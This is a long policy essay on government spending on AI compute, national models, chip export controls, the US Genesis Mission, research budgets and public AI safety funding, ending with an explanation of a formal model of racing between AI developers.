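EuroHPC, the European body that buys shared supercomputers, had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories" by October 2025. Each gives researchers and small companies access to a supercomputer and staff to help them use it. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using more than 70 times as much compute as JUPITER has. AI researchers also have to share JUPITER with climate scientists and physicists.

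In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and expected private investors to pay much of the cost. In April it raised the number of gigafactories to as many as five. By June, companies and governments had submitted 76 expressions of interest. EU ministers approved the legal basis for the plan in January 2026.

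The delay matters because, according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold during a three-year project. When the Commission made its proposal, the largest data centre had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, so a gigafactory with the newest chips would have been among the largest sites in the world. By late 2026 Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had well over a million H100-equivalents.

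Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million, has 5,448 chips like JUPITER's and opened fully in July 2025. In August 2024 the government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer that its predecessor had promised Edinburgh, then revived the project ten months later with £750 million. It now plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, the same pace at which the public sector has been falling behind.

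In April 2026 Britain also launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies. The fund is much smaller than China's guidance funds. At $1.33 to the pound, it is worth about $670 million, or 1.3 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The table shows the same comparison for the other projects.

| Public project | Total cost | Days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending |
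|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 2 |
| JUPITER | €500 million | 4 |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | 5 |
| European gigafactories | €20 billion (planned) | About 170 |

The comparison makes the public projects look larger than they are, because their totals cover several years and several users. But most of them were never meant to compete with companies like OpenAI, and a university group that needs 50 chips for a month still gains a lot from Isambard-AI. Only the gigafactories are large enough to support a developer near the frontier.

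### China's computing network

China's main public programme, East Data West Computing, began in 2022. It aims to build data centres inland, where land and electricity are cheap, and connect them to customers on the coast. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports eight regional hubs and about $28 billion of investment by August 2024, of which $6.1 billion was public. The state chose the locations, and other investors paid most of the cost.

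By May 2026 Inner Mongolia had about 17 percent of China's AI compute, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026). This was only about as much as Colossus 1, a single American campus, had. Projects already operating made up 7.46 percent of the investment planned for the region, so local officials expect to get the rest of the chips, though it is unclear from where. The central government has repeatedly told them not to overbuild, and many existing centres are mostly idle.

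Chinese cities also hand out compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. Vouchers bring customers to half-empty data centres and let companies choose their own projects, but they can also pay for work the companies would have done anyway. They may also buy slower computing than the same money would buy abroad, because regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That rule helps China's chipmakers but hurts its model developers, at least for now.

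### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea has made the most organised attempt to build a national model with public money. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams out of 15 applicants. LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The ministry provided chips and help with training data on a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million), which is less than OpenAI spends on compute in three days. It planned to review the models about every six months and drop the weakest until two teams remained in 2027.

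The target was 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Each team's model also had to be independent, so a team could not simply adapt a foreign open-weight model, though that would have been cheaper and might well have given a better result.

For the first review, in January 2026, the ministry allotted 40 points to benchmark results, 35 to experts' opinions and 25 to users' opinions. LG came first. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its score. Naver, the country's largest internet company, scored well enough to continue, but the ministry removed it because its model processed images with a component that Alibaba had trained. Both companies declined to apply again, and in February the ministry gave a vacant place to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

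How close LG came to the target is debatable. Its model, K-EXAONE, averaged 72 on 13 benchmarks that LG reported, or 104 percent of the 69 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3, an open-weight model of similar size from the previous summer. But on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K-EXAONE scored 32 when the best closed model scored about 50. Percentages of an index score don't mean much, but K-EXAONE was not within 5 percent of the best closed model by any reasonable conversion. It ranked about seventh among open-weight models, which is respectable after less than six months of public support.

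The support may not fully explain these results. LG released its first large model in 2021, and SK Telecom and Naver also had their own models before the contest, so these companies would probably have built something anyway. The ministry's chips are more likely to have changed what Upstage and Motif could attempt. The independence rule also excluded one of the strongest teams over a part that users would never notice. Whether that was sensible depends on whether South Korea wanted a good model or engineers who can build every part of one.

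### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes. They trained it on the centre's supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. That took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token.

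On the developers' general tests, the larger Apertus was about level with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of the same size released by Meta in July 2024. It was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best models of the time. So at release it was more than a year behind the best open-weight models, and further behind the closed ones.

Unlike the frontier companies, the Swiss team published its training code and the means to reconstruct the training data as well as the weights, and it left out of that data websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers. Researchers can use Apertus to study how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which is impossible with a closed model and difficult with most open-weight ones. Apertus seems good value as research equipment, though it would be a failure as a bid for leadership.

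### When money can't buy chips

Unlike South Korea and Switzerland, China often can't buy the chips it wants, because the United States has restricted sales to it of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most other countries, including India and Switzerland, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, but it showed that even friendly governments can't count on their supply.

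Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish report on the study, explains the method. The analysts counted and measured the cooling units to work out how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power it can use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips, and checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. They arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

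The 14-fold gap comes from differences in power and chip efficiency. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, or 5.6 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Nvidia's newest chips also do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power, and 5.6 × 2.5 = 14.

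Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. That is still only about 11 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage must be of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

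Two bottlenecks hold Huawei back, and American controls affect both. The more urgent is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used foreign memory, which the company had stockpiled or smuggled in large amounts. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make their own. If Huawei had to rely on them alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The other bottleneck is the processor itself. Without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, China's leading chip factory can fit only about half as many transistors in the same area as Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan can.

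Neither bottleneck is mainly a shortage of money. If a city gives its start-ups more compute vouchers while the supply of chips is fixed, the start-ups bid against one another for the same machines. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 to keep its limited compute for existing customers. Tom's Hardware, which reported this, notes that China can build the shell of a one-gigawatt data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Subsidies may raise supply by paying for chip factories, but these take years to build.

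Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many processors as Nvidia's comparable system and delivers nearly twice the computing speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, considers it arguably a generation ahead in how it connects its processors. However, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, it costs about $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for Nvidia's system, and uses about four times as much power. A dollar spent on the Huawei system therefore buys at least a third less computing speed.

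Cheap electricity is little help to China yet, because it has too few chips to use it. Heffernan, an investment writer, estimates that Huawei's entire chip output since 2025 would take up at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. Heffernan still thinks electricity will decide the contest, and points out that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Electricity may become decisive if China solves its chip problem.

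### How well the controls hold

Chinese companies have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they can also use foreign chips, whether legally imported or smuggled, and rent computers in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that counts all of these. The study puts China's current total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them in foreign data centres, and projects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent coming from American-designed chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the current total much lower, at about 2.8 million. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips.

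The United States has also relaxed its export rules. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. If that's right, a US licensing decision could matter more to Chinese AI than several years of Chinese government subsidies.

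The controls have probably deprived China of far more compute so far than they have encouraged it to produce. Opponents argue that the controls guarantee Huawei customers and so speed up the development of a rival. There is some evidence for this, as Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, has observed that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. But Chinese governments were trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and Huawei's own plans would leave it three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

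### How much a lead in compute is worth

The quality of Chinese models is harder to reconcile with the importance of compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that the American advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers use distillation aggressively and maliciously.

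If each doubling of compute adds the same lead, a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, gives a lead of a little over three months without distillation and less than two months with it. That is a poor return for a government that wants its national model to be first. It would have to keep doubling its compute, while a competitor could copy part of the result cheaply.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, which is another reason to doubt that having the biggest computer decides who leads in AI. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the essay.

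Kaplan compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further for particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o3. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming and is adjusted according to the results. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these examples show only that the scale of pretraining alone doesn't decide how capable a model is.

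Kaplan's figure puts the cost of a frontier training run close to what a government can afford. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. JUPITER could complete the run in four months if no one else used it, and Isambard-AI in about a year and a half. Anthropic told the software developer Willison (2025) that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

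Much of the $50 billion OpenAI needs goes to serving a billion users, an expense a national model could avoid. But Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company tries many ideas on smaller models before it trains the one it sells. Better algorithms come largely from these experiments, so they also depend on compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that paid only for the final training run would have to use methods published the year before.

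Some algorithms also help most at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer's advantage over the older long short-term memory network grows as models get bigger. A developer with little compute therefore gains less from such an advance, even with access to the research the day it is published.

Public money could help by funding shared machines such as JUPITER, which are good for experiments at a modest scale. A discovery made on one could be worth more than the machine cost to build. But if the researchers publish it, the companies with the most chips can use it too, as they did with Canadian research on neural networks.

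### The case for a model that doesn't lead

Many supporters of national models worry more about depending on OpenAI than about overtaking it, which few expect to do. An American company can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and the US government can order it to stop serving a country. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers avoids those risks and doesn't have to send confidential records abroad. A national model may also handle a small language better. Apertus's developers deliberately included Romansh, which a global company has little commercial reason to support.

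Open-weight models weaken this argument. Any government can download and keep Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far better than K-EXAONE or Apertus was at release. But relying on it has risks. Chinese models tend to avoid subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Moonshot could also stop releasing its models openly, and a country that had never trained its own would then have few people who knew how.

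The best reason for a national programme is therefore to keep those people and give them something to work on. The programme's models don't need to reach 95 percent of the frontier's performance to do that, and this purpose would justify a programme the size of Switzerland's more easily than it would justify a gigafactory.

As a cheaper compromise, Singapore funds SEA-LION, a project that adapts foreign open-weight models to the languages of Southeast Asia. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea's rules would have disqualified that version. Singapore still depends on others for the underlying model, but SEA-LION's users get most of the benefit of that model's training at a fraction of the cost. This is probably the better choice for a country that mainly wants its people and companies to use AI.

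## What public budgets steer AI research towards, including safety

Public money can matter without changing who leads if it pays for kinds of AI that nobody would otherwise build, as with Apertus and SEA-LION.

How far a government can steer research depends on how willing researchers are to change subject. The economist Kyle Myers measured this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using grants that the US National Institutes of Health had reserved for particular topics. He found that scientists needed a lot of extra money to move even slightly away from their existing work. Steering may be cheaper in AI, because AI methods probably carry over between subjects more easily than laboratory skills do. But researchers can also relabel their existing work to fit a funder's topic, and the funder may find it hard to tell whether the work has changed.

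### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American programme for using AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order calls for a shared platform on which researchers can train models on scientific data and create AI agents to test hypotheses. The Department of Energy leads the work because it has 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers.

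In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges. They come largely from projects its laboratories were already running, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP). One challenge is to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and more than halve their operating costs. Others concern fusion, the electricity grid, nuclear clean-up and particle accelerators. These tasks are very different from what chatbots do, and IFP expects many of them to need specially built models.

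In March the department offered $293 million for teams to work on the challenges. More than 5,000 applied (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and in July the department selected 278, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the selected projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Selection only begins negotiations, which the department can still cancel.

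The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission awards average about $1 million, which OpenAI spends on compute in roughly 11 minutes. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award gives an Idaho National Laboratory project $60 million over three years to speed up reactor design. That is a fifth of the money on offer. It is also four times the $15 million maximum the department had advertised, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

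Grants of this size can't fund a frontier model, but they could fund data that companies later find useful. Brookhaven, a national laboratory, started the collection that became the Protein Data Bank, a public record of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts those shapes and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company paid for the model, but it could hardly have attempted the problem without the data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) now plans to spend $100 million on similar datasets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). However, AlphaFold is a hand-picked success, and many public datasets have never attracted a company's interest.

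IFP supports Genesis but thinks it has too many aims. The executive order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. By July 2026 the programme's list of challenges had grown from 26 to 33.

### How much of the money is new

Announced commitments to the programme also grew much larger that July. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, on subjects from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. The 278 projects belong to the $293 million call, as MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* shows, although some news reports conflated the two July announcements.

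Most of the $5 billion the U.S. has pledged for AI in government-backed research doesn't seem to be extra money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

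| Announcement | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly existing Energy Department budgets |
| Call for projects, March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly existing Energy Department budgets |
| New AI and quantum office, requested for fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Money Congress had approved for hydrogen projects |
| Agency commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Agencies' own budgets, partly for fiscal 2027 |
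| Company pledges, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. According to IFP, a 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department new money, with $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The first two funding rounds came to $613 million. Even if all the money from the 2025 law went into them, more than half of the total was money the department already had. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the first round went largely to the national laboratories.

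The company pledges look like crowding in, though probably on a smaller scale than their stated value suggests, since companies are likely to value their credits at list price, which is more than the computing costs them. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among the contributors. In return, the companies get access to the department's data and expertise, and scientists learn to work with their products.

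Moving existing money can change research more than adding new money would, because it also ends other work. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But the department's 2027 budget request suggests such a shift. It would cut the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, by 13 percent, and that office's biology and environment division by 54 percent. It would even cut research in mathematics and computing while increasing investment in AI and supercomputers (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). "We can't abandon the rest of science," one long-time observer of the department told the journalist Adrian Cho when Genesis began.

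The administration needs Congress to agree to all this, and a House committee has already left the $1.2 billion for the new office out of its bill.

### What Congress did about the National Science Foundation

For fiscal 2027 the administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 55 percent, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that he welcomed the $293 million for Genesis but worried that it came alongside such a cut. He pointed out that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers.

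Congress had rejected a similar request the year before. The administration wanted a 57 percent cut for fiscal 2026, but the two parties agreed on $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. That was a cut of about 4 percent.

The amount for 2027 is still undecided. *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that a House panel approved $7 billion in April, a 20 percent cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* has $8.8 billion, which *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes as a modest increase. Negotiators had not settled the amounts in November, and a temporary funding law runs out on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight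 in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A 55 percent cut looks unlikely, since neither chamber has proposed anything close to it.

Congress has been less successful at controlling how the NSF divides its money. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter on science policy, found that the foundation's research account was just under $7.2 billion in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Within it, the budget of the directorate that develops technology with outside partners grew by 46 percent, to $901 million. The six traditional research directorates lost 16 percent, or $860 million, with social science down 40 percent and biology down 27 percent. Congress had said that no directorate's budget should fall by more than 5 percent, but the budgets of all six did. The technology directorate's gain equals only about a third of their loss, so most of the money they lost went elsewhere in the account.

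Money that Congress approves may also arrive late. When lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, he said he wasn't aware of the details. The White House also wants to shift billions of dollars of federal research money from universities to individual scientists and AI projects. It cites competition with China as the reason, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*. American research may therefore change direction considerably even if the NSF's total budget hardly changes.

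Evidence of harm to AI research itself is still anecdotal. Liu quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina whose computer science department limited how many graduate researchers it took because it lacked funds. But the department began doing this in 2024, before the present administration took office.

### What the armed forces buy

The Defense Department's share of American AI spending ranges from about 12 to 99 percent, depending on what one counts. According to Stanford HAI, it accounted for 74 percent of federal AI contracts in 2024 but only about 2 percent of AI grants. Grants came to about $5 billion and contracts to $0.8 billion, so its share of the two combined was about 12 percent. Health agencies and the NSF gave out nearly 80 percent of the grants. Defence accounts for about 21 percent of NITRD's research budgets for fiscal 2025, which exclude ordinary purchases.

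The highest figure comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study of federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention artificial intelligence. The Defense Department had $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential contract value, or 98.9 percent. But these amounts are ceilings, mostly in contracts that price each order separately, and the department may never place all the orders. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, up from $675 million in the previous edition of the study. Civilian agencies still fund most academic AI research, but the military is by far the largest buyer of finished systems.

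The armed forces want some things that consumers don't ask for. The Genesis challenges include faster design, testing and certification of weapon components, and software to trace the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. The Defense Department expects to put more than $200 million into Genesis in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027, together about 30 percent of the $5 billion. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, is especially interested in quantum computing and in digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real objects such as a factory or an engine.

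Digital twins have civilian uses, and a military customer can pay for early versions that no company would buy. Weapons research is less likely to spread because much of it is secret. This may help explain why Gazzani and colleagues found a weaker link between the Defense Department's patents and productivity.

A large customer can also try to change how it is allowed to use a model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Denford and colleagues write that this effectively ended its work with the whole federal government. That now looks overstated, because Anthropic was one of the companies contributing to Genesis in October. The Pentagon has limited leverage over a company with many other customers.

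### China's emphasis on use

China's government puts more emphasis on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. The "AI Plus" plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It is unclear how anyone would measure adoption, but local officials can easily tell from the targets what Beijing wants from them.

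In a research memo that Liu describes, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that the decisive advantage in the long run will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, not simply to the one with the best models. If he is right, China's emphasis on adoption is the better one, and the value of Genesis depends on how many laboratories and agencies use its tools.

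China and the United States differ only in degree. Science is the first heading in China's plan, and the White House warns that China is investing heavily in basic research. Genesis includes some routine office work, such as halving the time spent on planning and paperwork at hazardous nuclear sites.

The best evidence that Chinese public demand has changed the direction of AI comes from Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, who measured how much police contracts boosted facial-recognition software.

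### How companies shape research topics

Companies now produce more than 90 percent of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI, and increasingly withhold the training code and the size of the training data. Industry also hired about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson.

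In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used the text of a large collection of preprints to measure the variety of topics in AI research. They found that this variety had stopped growing. Companies' research covered a narrower range of topics than universities' but had more influence. It concentrated on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and needs a lot of data and computing power. Companies did less work on other methods, on health and on the social effects of AI.

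Narrowing isn't necessarily bad, since researchers may have crowded into deep learning because it worked better than the alternatives. ChatGPT, which came out after the study, gave them even more reason to do so. But neural networks were unpopular for decades, which suggests some caution about neglecting the alternatives.

Public grants probably offset some of companies' influence on AI research. Health agencies give out over 40 percent of federal AI grants, and health is one of the subjects that Klinger and colleagues found companies neglecting. Babina's study provides better evidence. American university researchers' patents had narrower uses after they lost federal funding, which suggests that the grants had kept their work broader. The 42-country study by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues also found more novel patents after governments began to support AI. None of these studies shows that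 grants can offset companies' influence across the whole field, and companies' greater spending makes it doubtful.

Genesis may even strengthen companies' influence on research methods. Its award winners get access to AI models and software from the industry partners, so a chemist who might have tried something different has a good reason to start with a commercial language model. But the chemist still chooses the research question, which may matter more than the method.

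### Why markets underfund safety research

Companies have good reason to fund safety work that customers will pay for, such as making an AI agent less likely to delete their files. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If the company publishes its methods, its competitors benefit too. This is the spillover argument for public research. Another argument is that a company may not want to look very hard for problems with its own product.

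Britain has the best-funded public body for this work. Its AI Security Institute received £66 million in 2025/26 and will get £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to the science ministry, DSIT. With inflation at 2 percent, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about 16 percent less than the 2025/26 one. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their experience helps the institute understand the companies' systems, but it may also lead staff to think too much like the companies.

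The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a much smaller budget. Congress's fiscal 2026 funding deal gave it up to $10 million for expansion, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. At $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and no computing. The deal also requires the parent agency to compare American and Chinese AI capabilities, which will take some of its effort.

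| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fiscal 2026 deal | Up to $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026–2030 | £60 million (about $80 million) |
| UK research funding for AI, 2026–2030 | £400 million (about $530 million) |
| US federal AI R&D, fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | About $50 billion |

The third row is the yearly average of the £1.6 billion that UKRI, Britain's main research funder, has set aside for AI over four years. Britain therefore spends about 15 pence on its safety institute for every pound of that funding. The institute gets £240 million, or 12 percent, of the £2 billion that the government has promised for its AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In the United States, $10 million is about a quarter of one percent of federal AI R&D spending.

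These ratios understate public spending on safety, because some ordinary research grants also pay for it. UKRI's priorities include explainable AI, or research into why a system gave a particular answer. Even so, the true American figure would have to be many times higher than the one given here to match the British proportion.

Companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety work. If OpenAI spent 1 percent of its compute budget on safety, that would be $500 million, about six times the British institute's entire budget. Public bodies are therefore unlikely to do as much safety work as companies, but they can offer independence because they have no product to sell.

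Governments also fund outside researchers, though the grants are small. The British institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million for projects of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its topics include criminal misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems. The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It began with £15 million from a group that included the British and Canadian governments, Amazon and Anthropic. In the United States, the NSF and a philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023. A deep cut to the NSF would threaten one of the few American public sources of such grants.

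### Whether safety money backfires

Some critics worry that public funding for AI safety lets companies spend less of their own money on safety and more on capability. Evidence on research subsidies in general is mildly reassuring, because companies in the studies Fornaro reviewed rarely cut their own research by as much as the state contributed. But those studies cover subsidies to companies, while the British institute spends its money on its own staff and outside researchers. A company could still save money by leaving some tests to the institute, which does them for free.

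Public funding for AI safety is too small to speed up the race much by freeing up companies' money. If all £60 million a year replaced companies' own safety spending and they put the savings into compute, it would cover about 14 hours of compute spending by OpenAI alone. The more realistic danger is that the public money adds nothing to safety, although in some formal models of racing, cheaper safety can also lead competitors to take bigger risks. Companies contributed to the Alignment Project, which is weak evidence that public funding attracts private safety spending instead of replacing it, but they may have taken the money from their own safety budgets.

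The worry that safety research makes AI more capable is harder to dismiss, because this has already happened. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In its 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to help create ChatGPT. No government had to pay for this work, because it was useful enough for companies to fund it.

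A public funder can reduce the problem by choosing its topics carefully. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests closely track a model's general capability. Companies will make progress on those tests anyway as they build better models. Other problems get worse as models improve. For example, a more capable model usually knows more about dangerous pathogens. A company has little commercial reason to pay for thorough tests of such knowledge, and some reason not to publish the results, so a public institute's money is likely to achieve more there.

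## How a race can trade safety for speed: the models

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how racing could make AI less safe. In these models, each competitor, whether a company or a country, decides how much safety to give up for speed while the others do the same. The models are more useful for explaining why a competitor would cut corners, and which kinds of public spending would encourage it, than for predicting disasters. They can't show how likely a disaster is, because the modellers choose the numbers that go into them.

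### A leader with a rival close behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

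A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The laggard has two options:

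- It can overtake, which gives it a success worth 1 with a probability of almost *s* − *D*.
- It can let the leader win, which gives it an outcome worth 1 − *e* with probability *s*.

The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

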